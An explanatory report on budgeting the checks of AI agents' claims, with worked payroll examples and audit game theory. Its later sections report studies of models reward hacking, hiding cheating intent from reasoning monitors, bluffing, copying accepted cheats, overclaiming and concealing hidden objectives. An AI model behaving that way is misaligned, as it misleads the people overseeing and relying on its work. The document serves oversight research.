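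Their helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites each solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a model trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. Some of that gap may be because the third model had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof. Kim and Lee thought the translated solutions looked shorter and better organised, but they didn't test whether people could check them more accurately.

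## How to divide a limited checking budget

The reader of an ordinary report has several unrelated claims and limited time, so the first decision is which claims to check at all.

Suppose a claim is false with probability *p*. If it is false, a check will catch the error with probability *d*, which is one minus the check's soundness error. Let *L* be the loss that the reader avoids by catching the error before acting on the claim, and let *c* be the cost of the check in the same unit. Without the check, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the reader pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average from errors that the check misses. The check is worth making if it lowers the total, which means

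*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*.

*L* depends on what the reader will do. If the company will keep its new database regardless of why the old one was slow, a wrong diagnosis does little harm, so checking it isn't worth an hour of anyone's time.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming applied a version of this rule to factories, as SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of faulty parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a faulty one. Otherwise it should inspect none. In one of his examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a faulty circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty, but 0.015% were, so the company wasted almost 30 cents per circuit. Deming's rule is all or nothing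 because each part is equally likely to be faulty. An agent's claims differ in *p*, *d*, *L* and *c*, so a reader can sensibly check some and skip the rest.

### The payroll report on a budget

Here are invented estimates for the payroll report, with *L* and *c* in minutes of staff time:

| Claim | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | Expected loss averted (*p·d·L*) | Averted per minute (*p·d·L*/*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
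| Exit code | 0.05 | 0.9 | 200 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Count | 0.10 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Parse | 0.02 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Proof | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Cause | 0.30 | 0.6 | 500 | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Value | 0.30 | 0.5 | 300 | 45 | 45 | 1 |

The ten minutes for the proof are mostly for reading the formal statement. The hour for the causal claim is for repeating a measurement, and the 45 minutes for the value claim are for asking a few employees. For that last claim, *p* is the chance that the users would reject the design.

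A reader with a fixed budget should start with the checks that avert the most loss per minute, working down the last column: count, exit code, proof, parse, cause, value. The first four checks take 12.5 of the 117.5 minutes needed for all six, and they avert 60 of 195 minutes of expected loss. Adding the cause check brings the totals to 72.5 minutes of checking and 150 minutes averted. The value check only breaks even, since it takes 45 minutes and averts 45. Even after all six checks, the reader would face another 116 minutes of expected loss from errors that the checks miss.

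This ranking can fail because each check has to be done in full. Suppose the reader has 72 minutes. The four quick checks leave 59.5 minutes, half a minute too little to check the cause. The value check still fits, so a reader who follows the ranking and skips whatever doesn't fit averts 105 minutes of loss. Leaving out the half-minute parse check makes room for the cause check and averts 149 minutes of loss.

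Choosing the best set of indivisible items within a limit is called the knapsack problem. With six checks, a reader can compare all 64 combinations. For long lists, following the ranking is usually good enough. The total value of the chosen checks falls short of the best possible total by less than the value of the first check that didn't fit, which is a small loss if every check is small compared with the budget.

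*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by a similar ratio. It multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how readily a reviewer could correct it, then divides by the cost of review. In a test on 720 answers, half of them wrong, a simulated reviewer could look at a fifth. Ranking by the ratio and ranking by risk alone both selected almost only wrong answers, but the reviewer could correct about 102 of those the ratio selected, compared with 43 of those selected by risk alone.

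The benchmark favours the ratio somewhat, because the type of error determined both an answer's place in the ranking and whether the reviewer could correct it. Every review also used the same share of the budget, so the benchmark can't show whether dividing by that share helps. Ranking by the ratio selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because such errors are hard to correct. A reader who always follows a ranking may therefore leave one kind of error entirely unchecked.

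### When the estimates change

Each ratio is a product of estimates, so a single new fact can move a claim from one end of the list to the other:

| New fact | Revised estimate | Averted per minute | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company will spend two weeks rewriting its locking code if the diagnosis is right | *L* = 4,800 for the cause | 14.4 | Fifth to first |
| The agent's past diagnoses were right nine times out of ten | *p* = 0.1 for the cause | 0.5 | Fifth to last, and not worth checking |
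| Permission to read the salaries takes half an hour to get | *c* = 31 for the count | 0.3 | First to last, and not worth checking |

Many errors in the estimates don't change which claims get checked. If *p* for the count were 0.08, the exit code would rank above it, but the reader would still check both. It is worth improving the estimates for claims near the point where the budget runs out. In Park and colleagues' test, the ratio always outperformed risk alone when the estimates of how easily a reviewer could correct each kind of mistake had random errors of up to 0.1. With errors of up to 0.3, it did so in 84% of trials.

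A company can estimate *p* from fully checked past reports. To estimate *d*, it can plant errors and see how many its reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. *L* is harder to estimate because people disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled the risk of 125 agent actions, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

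### What a partial check shows about a long report

A report with 80 claims may be too long to rank claim by claim. The reader could instead check a few claims at random and accept the report if they all pass. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates the predictive value of such a pass, which is the probability that the whole report is reliable given that the checked part contained no error.

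Suppose a report has *n* claims and the reader checks *b* of them at random. The report is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with *f* false claims. A reliable report always passes. An unreliable one passes only if the reader happens to choose none of the false claims, which has probability

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If the reader thought beforehand that the report was reliable with probability *r*, then by Bayes' rule

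predictive value of a pass = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*).

In this example, a report makes ten claims, of which two are false if the report is unreliable and none are false if it is reliable. Five checks of an unreliable report miss both false claims with probability 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. A reader who was 50% confident that the report was reliable, and whose five checks find no errors, is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22) ≈ 82% confident. If the report has 80 claims and still at most two errors, five checks miss both 88% of the time, and finding no errors raises confidence only to 53%.

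| Claims in the report | Chance that an unreliable report passes five checks | Confidence after a pass | Checks needed for 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

Adding true claims to a report therefore makes its false ones harder to catch with a fixed number of checks. Across reliable and unreliable reports together, the share that pass rises from 61% at ten claims to 94% at 80, but passing becomes weaker evidence that a report is reliable. Bańka and Chudziak prove that, for a fixed number of checks and errors, adding claims never makes a pass more informative. This effect is much weaker if the number of errors grows with the report. When a fifth of the claims in an unreliable report are false, confidence that a report is reliable after it passes five checks falls only from 82% at ten claims to 76%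 at 80.

Whether a pass justifies accepting the report depends on the stakes. If accepting a reliable report gains *V* and accepting an unreliable one loses *L*, the reader should accept only when their confidence that the report is reliable is at least *L* / (*V* + *L*). If the loss is three times the gain, this threshold is 75%. Five checks that find no errors would then be enough for the report with ten claims but not for the one with 80.

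Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures with claims from two fact-checking datasets, but the test was easy because they assumed that a check always catches a false claim. If each check catches a false claim only 80% of the time, confidence in the ten-claim report drops from 82% to about 75%. They also assumed that all claims matter equally. The median coding report has four claims, so dilution matters mainly for longer documents, such as research reports and audits.

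Dilution may seem to contradict the result that 90 spot checks are enough for ten million labelled messages. When a reader checks a small part of a long report, *q* is close to

(1 − *f*/*n*)ᵇ,

which is the formula for spot checks with *f*/*n* in place of *ε*. In the robust computations that Chen and colleagues study, a false result needs many wrong answers, so the share of errors can't fall below *ε* however long the computation is. A report is unreliable if even one claim is false, and that share shrinks as the report grows. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of two false claims among 80, a reader has to check 72.

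### Claims and errors that are connected

The ranking treats the six payroll claims as separate. But suppose the agent chose its design because it blamed lock contention. Then the 300 minutes at stake in the design also depend on the diagnosis, so *L* for the cause rises to 800 and its ratio to 2.4, ahead of the parse. The reader should also check the diagnosis before asking employees about the design, because the company would abandon the design if the diagnosis were wrong.

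*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such dependencies as a graph. Each intermediate claim gets the weakest status found among its own checks and the claims it relies on, so one refuted claim undermines every claim that depends on it. The delivered result is an exception, because an agent can reach a correct result by a bad argument. The system checks the result against requirements that a separate model derives from the task without seeing the agent's account. A result supported only by the recorded tool calls, and not by the files the agent left behind, remains "unverified".

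They tried this on 36 command-line tasks where an agent had succeeded in some of its five attempts and failed in others. The system picked a successful attempt for 30 tasks, while a method in which the same model scored the transcripts did so for 24. The comparison may make the system look better than it is, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had succeeded.

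Errors can also be connected, which reduces the value of a second check. Suppose two checkers accept false claims at rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept the same false claim:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If one checker misses 10% of false claims, another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.5% of false claims. If the worse checker also misses every false claim that the better one misses, both miss 5%, and using the worse checker as well catches no additional false claims.

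As with panels of model judges, choosing checkers from different model families helped little in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. They used two methods to read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims under one method and 8.4% under the other, while mixed pairs both accepted 8.9% under each. Using the same model to write and check a claim is worse still. For all six models in *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it. A second check is therefore more useful if it is of a different kind, such as a measurement after a model's verdict.

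A failed check is also evidence about the claims the reader hasn't checked yet. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out that AI errors tend to recur from one case to the next, unlike one person's idiosyncratic mistakes. If the row count is false, the reader might raise the probability that the diagnosis is wrong from 0.3 to 0.6, which doubles its ratio to 3. It therefore makes sense to rerank the remaining checks after every failure.

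Sometimes one failure is enough to send the whole report back. The reader should then rank claims by *p·d*/*c* and ignore *L*, because that order finds a failure soonest for the time spent. For the payroll report, this puts the count first and the cause last. If the errors are independent, the reader spends about 88 minutes on average before finding a failure or finishing, compared with 105 in the reverse order. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to many candidate answers that share one budget. A single failed criterion rules an answer out, so quick checks can screen the candidates and leave slower ones for those that still look plausible.

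### Set-up costs and actions that nobody can undo

The half-minute parse check assumes that the company already has a schema. If preparing a check costs *S* and the company will use it *n* times, the preparation is worthwhile only if

*n*(*p·d·L* − *c*) > *S*.

Each parse check takes half a minute and prevents one minute of loss, for a net saving of half a minute. A schema that takes four hours to write therefore saves time overall only after 480 files. Several checks can also share one set-up. A developer who has rebuilt the old payroll service to test for lock contention can also test the effect of the backup with little extra work, so it is better to weigh the two tests together.

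The timing of a check matters most when the agent is about to do something irreversible. While the old payroll table exists, a false count takes 100 minutes to fix. Once the agent has deleted the table, nobody can run the original check, and someone might have to rebuild the missing records from bank statements, which could take 5,000 minutes. Running the one-minute query before the deletion averts 500 minutes of expected loss.

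*POLAR* (2026) observes that one mistaken action can undo hours of correct work. The software it describes looks for a way to reverse each action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if there is none. This raised the average scores of four of the six agents tested on airline tasks. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that some needless refusals are acceptable, because people can recover from a refusal but not from a silent wrong action. The form of an instruction can determine whether a program can check it before carrying it out. For example, "Insert after line 12" gives the program nothing to compare with the file, so if the line numbers have changed, the text goes in the wrong place without warning.

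Expected loss is also a poor guide to disasters. It gives a 1% chance of losing 10,000 minutes the same weight as a certain loss of 100, but a company that couldn't survive the larger loss should spend more time preventing it.

### PRIME: choosing the next check

Software can apply a budget while an agent is still working. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, present a system for agents that compare records with an organisation's requirements. In their example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability for investigation if it has a description and either a severity rating with an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or a link to a published advisory. An agent that finds no curator's review might accept the report anyway, or give up without looking for the link. PRIME deals with both mistakes:

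1. Before any checking starts, it fixes the evidence routes, which are the combinations of checks that would justify each conclusion.
2. A separate program records every result and refuses any conclusion without a completed route.
3. The program finds the strongest conclusion that the agent can still reach within the remaining budget, and points the agent to the cheapest route to it.
4. If the agent stops early, the program can run the remaining checks itself.

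Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records about security, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Stronger conclusions score higher, provided the records support them. The highest possible average was 59.2 out of 100.

| Set-up | Unjustified conclusions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that sees the routes and its own results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| The same, but a program refuses unjustified conclusions | 0% | 30.1 |
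| With directions to the next check | 0% | 45.5 |
| With the remaining checks run automatically | 0% | 59.2 |

Telling the agent more about the requirements didn't make it more careful. An agent without the routes or a list of its results reached unjustified conclusions on only 13.0% of tasks, partly because it reached fewer conclusions overall. Refusal alone prevented unjustified conclusions, but the agent still missed many justified ones, so most of the gain in score came from choosing and completing the right checks. These figures are for Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024. The newer gpt-oss-20b scored 58.5 with directions alone, so a better agent may leave little for the program to finish.

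The zeros follow from the test's design, in which the rules were correct by definition and simple programs read the records exactly. When a language model had to judge passages of text instead, PRIME reached unsupported conclusions on 4.6% of tasks. Requiring a second judgement to agree with the first cut this to 0.8% and added 1.2 model calls per task. In another test, a model wrote the rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical trials. Those rules led to 70 unsupported conclusions about 1,999 trials. The rules had left out a certificate that can extend the deadline, and 55 of the 70 conclusions involved that certificate.

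PRIME always selects the strongest conclusion within reach, without estimating its chance of success. Khosravi and Huo show how this can waste a tight budget. In one case, the agent has a budget of three checks and uses them all on a strong conclusion, but the last condition fails. This leaves it with the weakest conclusion, although two other checks would have justified a stronger one. Multiplying each conclusion's value by its chance of success, as the payroll ranking does, could avoid this, but someone would have to estimate the chances. Khosravi and Huo also acknowledge that a fixed script works just as well when the location of every record is known.

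### Decisions that the report doesn't mention

The budget rule can rank only claims that somebody has listed. An agent might drop incomplete records from an analysis without mentioning it, even though this changes what the result means. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) study how well language models can find such decisions and the evidence a user would need to judge them.

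The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph method organises the record of a long task. An ordinary program groups the user's requests and the agent's actions and replies into units, links related units, and keeps a reference from each unit to the original text. A monitoring model then reads the organised record and lists the decisions that the user should verify.

One test used 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to find the decision that the user would object to. Using the ordinary transcript, the eight models cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34–55% of sessions. Every model did better with the graph, and the range rose to 37–61%. In another test, the researchers changed the behaviour of programs in ways that the programs' existing tests didn't catch. The graph raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating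 these changes from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1.

Long records remain difficult. With ordinary transcripts, three of the models found the right evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee that a model understands the decision. One model cited the right evidence more often with the graph but described the decisions slightly less accurately. The sessions include only decisions that users noticed and objected to, so the results may not apply to decisions they overlooked.

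The researchers also connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a check of an online service had passed because the program reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. In another, a new method beat the old one but had received a larger search budget. Codex reported both problems when it used the graph and neither when it worked without it. Five selected cases don't show how often this would happen, but in these two, a reader who checked only the reported result would have found it accurate.

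### Three checking policies

A company that doesn't want to estimate four numbers for every claim needs a simpler policy. It could check all the claims that take little effort to check, the claims with the highest stakes, or a random sample.

Running every quick check is easy to automate and needs no judgement about which claims matter. In the payroll report, it averts 4.8 minutes of loss per minute of checking, compared with 1.7 for running all six checks. Exact checks also don't waste time on false alarms. But the quick checks don't avert 135 of the 195 avertable minutes of loss, all of them in the diagnosis and the design, so this policy suits a company whose agents mostly do routine work.

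Checking by stakes puts people's time where a mistake would do the most harm. With 70 minutes, a reader who starts with the largest losses checks the proof and the diagnosis and averts 130 minutes of loss, more than twice as much as the four quick checks would avert. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that automated rules handle actions that are low-risk and reversible, and that people handle those that are high-impact or irreversible. It also proposes a limit on each reviewer's workload, beyond which the company must slow its agents or add reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives a reason for such limits. Every routine request uses attention that a dangerous one may need, and tired reviewers start approving everything. The weakness of this policy is that somebody has to recognise the stakes in advance, and a claim wrongly marked as minor may never be checked.

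Random checking gives every claim some chance of inspection, including kinds of claims nobody thought to worry about. It also keeps agents that adapt to the checking policy from predicting which claims will be checked. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a policy in which audits happen with a fixed probability and cover a fixed number of randomly chosen claim types. But random checks are inefficient for finding a few serious errors in a long report, because most of the checks will fall on other claims.

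Their main use is to show whether the estimates are still accurate. Deming's rule assumes a steady share of faulty parts, so SPC for Excel advises factories that have stopped inspecting to keep testing enough parts to tell whether that share has changed. The engineer Emmanuel Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that some processes never improved enough for full inspection to stop. An agent's error rate can change with a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task, and a company that checks only the claims it already distrusts won't notice when the others become less reliable.

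These policies work well together. I would not spend staff time on claims that a program can check in a second. Those checks should run on every report, and staff should spend most of their time on the claims with the highest stakes. Checking a small random sample of the remaining claims shows whether the company's estimates of *p* are still right. If all 50 claims in a random sample are true, and the checks are reliable, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the remaining claims are false.

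## How agents respond to what is checked

The budget rule treats *p*, the chance that a claim is false, as fixed. That is reasonable for the circuits in Deming's television sets, because inspecting circuits doesn't change how the next ones behave. It is less reasonable for agents, because developers train models on the results of checks, which can change both *p* and *d*, the chance that a check catches an error.

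Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 38% are wrong in ways that a check catches, and 2% are wrong in ways that it misses. The check catches 38 of every 40 wrong answers, so *d* is 0.95. The developer then rewards answers that pass until the model stops giving answers that fail. If the remaining answers keep their old proportions, about 97% are right, up from 60%, but the check catches none of the remaining errors, so *d* has fallen to zero. The proportions may also change, because on questions where the model gives passing wrong answers more often than right ones, training will mostly reinforce the wrong answers.

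### Easy to check, easy to train

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. More precisely, the ease of training depends on five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
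5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size meets all five criteria. Google's AlphaEvolve has made progress on similar problems by generating candidate solutions and testing them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years, and to be much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

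Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that didn't meet these conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

The fourth condition is the worrying one, because a check can meet the other four and still measure the wrong thing. For instance, a model trained to write configuration files that parse might set the overtime rate to 15 instead of 1.5.

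### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

Another of their examples is a contractor who renovates a house. The contractor puts effort *t*₁ into care and attention to detail, which nobody can measure, and *t*₂ into finishing on time, which the homeowner can. The homeowner pays a fixed sum plus *α* times the measured result. The model assumes that:

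- the contractor's cost depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂
- the contractor is willing to work up to a certain total without a bonus
- the job is worthless to the homeowner if *t*₁ is zero

If *α* is zero, the contractor doesn't care how the unpaid effort is divided and will do as the homeowner asks. If *α* is even slightly above zero, every hour spent on care costs the contractor part of the bonus, so all the effort goes into speed. Suppose the job is worth *t*₁ × *t*₂, the hours spent on care times the hours spent on speed, and the contractor will work ten hours without a bonus. Splitting those hours evenly produces 5 × 5 = 25. With a bonus, the contractor might work twelve hours, but all of them would go into speed, producing 0 × 12 = 0. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum.

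The result is this extreme because care is essential and the contractor can freely swap one kind of effort for the other. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the bonus for one task should be smaller when competing tasks are harder to measure, and that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. A developer could similarly try rewarding one model for passing tests and having a different model, without that training, write the report.

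Catalini and colleagues apply this theory to AI, but its assumptions only partly fit a trained model. An agent has a limited number of tokens within a run, so those it uses to pass tests aren't available for reading files. Training doesn't divide a fixed amount of effort in the same way, because a model that gets better at one task may get better at others too. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, rewarding basic skills becomes more attractive.

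A model also doesn't weigh pay against effort, as a contractor does. The closest equivalent to the contractor's unpaid work is whatever honest behaviour the model had before it was rewarded for passing checks, and training can permanently change that behaviour. The theory is therefore a good reason to look for neglect of unmeasured work, but it can't be used to predict how much there will be.

### Scores that rise while the work gets worse

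Recent experiments have found such neglect, and sometimes decline. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan, 2026) trained a model against deliberately weakened checkers on a task where a program could compute the true quality of every answer. With one lenient checker, the model learned to pad its answers. Its score from that checker ended at 0.940, while its true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 new episodes.

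*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell. Corrections from audits reversed the trend. The paper also proves that no method that uses only the verifier's own record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The training record therefore can't replace an audit, just as an agent's own log can't show that the agent left nothing out.

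Human approval is an imperfect check too. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to over 80%. On questions about politics, the frequency of weasel words rose by about 9.8% and that of unverified claims by 4.2%. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, rose by 4.1%.

Capability alone doesn't explain how often a model overclaims. *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on real requests from scientists, found overclaiming in between 6.4% and 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. GPT-5.6-luna overclaimed in 9.7% and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, although their overall scores were only 0.16 points apart. The test can't show which training choices caused the difference.

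### How often to audit

An inspection game is a simple model of one party who may cheat and another who may check. Suppose an agent gains *g* from a false claim that nobody detects. If an audit catches the claim, the agent loses that gain and pays a penalty *P*. A true claim brings it nothing either way. If the company audits with probability *a*, a false claim brings the agent an average of

(1 − *a*)*g* − *aP*,

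which is zero when *a* = *g*/(*g* + *P*). With *g* = 1 and *P* = 4, the agent is indifferent at an audit rate of 20%. Lying pays below that rate and honesty pays above it.

If an audit catches a false claim only with probability *d*, the audit rate has to be *g*/(*d*(*g* + *P*)). For the check on the payroll agent's diagnosis, *d* is 0.6, so the company would need to audit slightly more than a third of such diagnoses, which would take an average of about 20 minutes per diagnosis. If *d* were below 0.2, even auditing every claim wouldn't deter the agent.

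The audit rate has to be high enough for each claim that the agent might falsify. If a company always audits the first claim in a five-claim report, its overall rate is 20%, but an agent that knows the rule can lie in the other four. A company that runs only the four quick checks on the payroll report audits two thirds of the claims but never the diagnosis. Audits should therefore be unpredictable, and some must cover the tiers that take more work to check.

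The company also has to stick to its policy. If it decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile, the agent can't always be honest in equilibrium, because the company would then stop auditing and the agent would gain from lying again. Instead, the agent lies just often enough for an audit to break even. By the budget rule, this happens when *p* = *c*/(*dL*), which for the diagnosis is 60/(0.6 × 500), or 20%. A bigger penalty then reduces how often the company audits, but not how often the agent lies. The company can avoid this by committing in advance to an audit rate slightly above one third, provided it keeps auditing even when it finds nothing.

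#### Why a model may not respond this way

A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't receive *g* or incur *P*. Audits affect it only if their results reach its training or the text it reads. Even in training, rewards can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries, so a model that never admits to an incomplete review can't be rewarded for admitting it. Audits also can't deter an agent from making a false claim if it has no indication that the claim is false.

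A penalty can also make cheating harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which developers rewarded agents for satisfying a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. In that case, the audits reduced *d* instead of *p*.

### When training makes a model bluff

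Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a training version of this game. A model sees a program and says whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can test. If it answers "correct", nobody checks the answer. The model earns *b* for answering "correct" and *r* for a failing input that the checker accepts.

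On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays *b*. An honest attempt pays *r* if it succeeds, which happens with probability *p* (here the model's success rate, not the chance that a claim is false). The training method compares eight answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Honesty should therefore survive if

*pr*/*b* > 1.

One model found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. In seven set-ups with small models, covering code, logic puzzles and school maths, no run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsing.

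Below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether checking improved the model's work. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so both gave the same expected reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked models ended at least 60% honest, while all nine lottery models ended at most 20% honest. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model's success rate, *p*, rose, and honesty recovered if *pr* rose above *b* before the model had mostly stopped trying.

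On the logic puzzles, the models that learned to bluff retained the relevant information. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity before this training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

A larger reward for the honest verdict can make a model more likely to call correct programs buggy. When *pr*/*b* was 3, the share of correct programs that two coding models recognised fell from 80% and 74% to 45% and 52%. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor can respond separately to each task, but a model uses the same weights for all of them, so a reward for saying "buggy" on one task can make it say "buggy" on others.

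A better method was to start with a large reward and reduce it once the model improved. On the harder logic puzzles, three models trained this way ended up 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for three trained with the smaller reward from the start.

### Agents that see one another's results

Checks can change agents' behaviour without any training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on ImpossibleBench problems, which agents can pass only by breaking a rule against cheating. Some agents could see a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automated check had accepted it.

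| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows combine several experiments, all with GPT-5.6-luna. The AI reviewer was a good check by the usual standard, since it approved only one of 172 cheats. But rejecting the cheats didn't stop other agents from learning from them, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.

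Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that the "accepted" label may act as permission. When agents had no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after a single sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The second is that the record supplies a method, because every honest solution failed and the cheat showed how to pass. That would explain why rejected cheats spread too.

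The effect partly carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

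Timing also mattered. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. It is still unclear whether removing rejected cheats from the record also helps.

These rates don't apply to every model or workplace. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 suggests that bad behaviour can spread between agents outside experiments, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it's unclear how strong this effect is. Agents probably found the shared message board only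 if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

When a company uses many agents, one false pass can therefore raise *p* for every later claim by agents that see it, so the loss *L* from missing an error in a shared record is larger than the damage from that error alone.

### Cheap to do, expensive to check

Companies have incentives too, and they may deploy agents whose work they can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues describe a "runaway risk zone" of tasks that an agent can do for less than a person's wage but that cost more to verify than anyone is willing to pay. In their model, the cost of verification is

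wage × time until the truth emerges / experience of the checker.

An experienced checker can judge sooner but charges more. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but earns three times the wage, verification costs 1.5 times as much.

In the payroll estimates, a company that runs only the four quick checks still faces about 251 minutes of expected loss per report. After 1,000 similar reports, it should expect to lose about 4,200 hours to undetected errors, even if it fixed every error its checks found. Some of the harm may fall on other people, such as employees who are paid late. Catalini and colleagues call unchecked work of this kind a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the company keeps the savings while others share the risk. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini compares it to "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes".

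One proposed measure of the problem is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This can be misleading because the two shares may cover different tasks. If agents can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to verify only the other half, the difference is zero, even though nobody can afford to check any of the agents' work. A better measure counts the tasks that agents can do cheaply but people can't afford to verify.

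The theory also predicts a shortage of checkers, because agents take over the junior work that gives people experience. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that capable checkers have already become scarcer or measure how much hidden risk companies have accumulated.

### Whether honesty carries over

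One reply to these worries is that a model trained to be honest about claims people can check may also become more honest about claims they can't. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) provide the most encouraging evidence in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right.

They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only one airline's flights despite the higher price, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When they asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it, while the trained model almost always admitted it. Training raised the F1 score for detecting hidden objectives from 0 to 0.98. False admissions were rare, at 0–1%.

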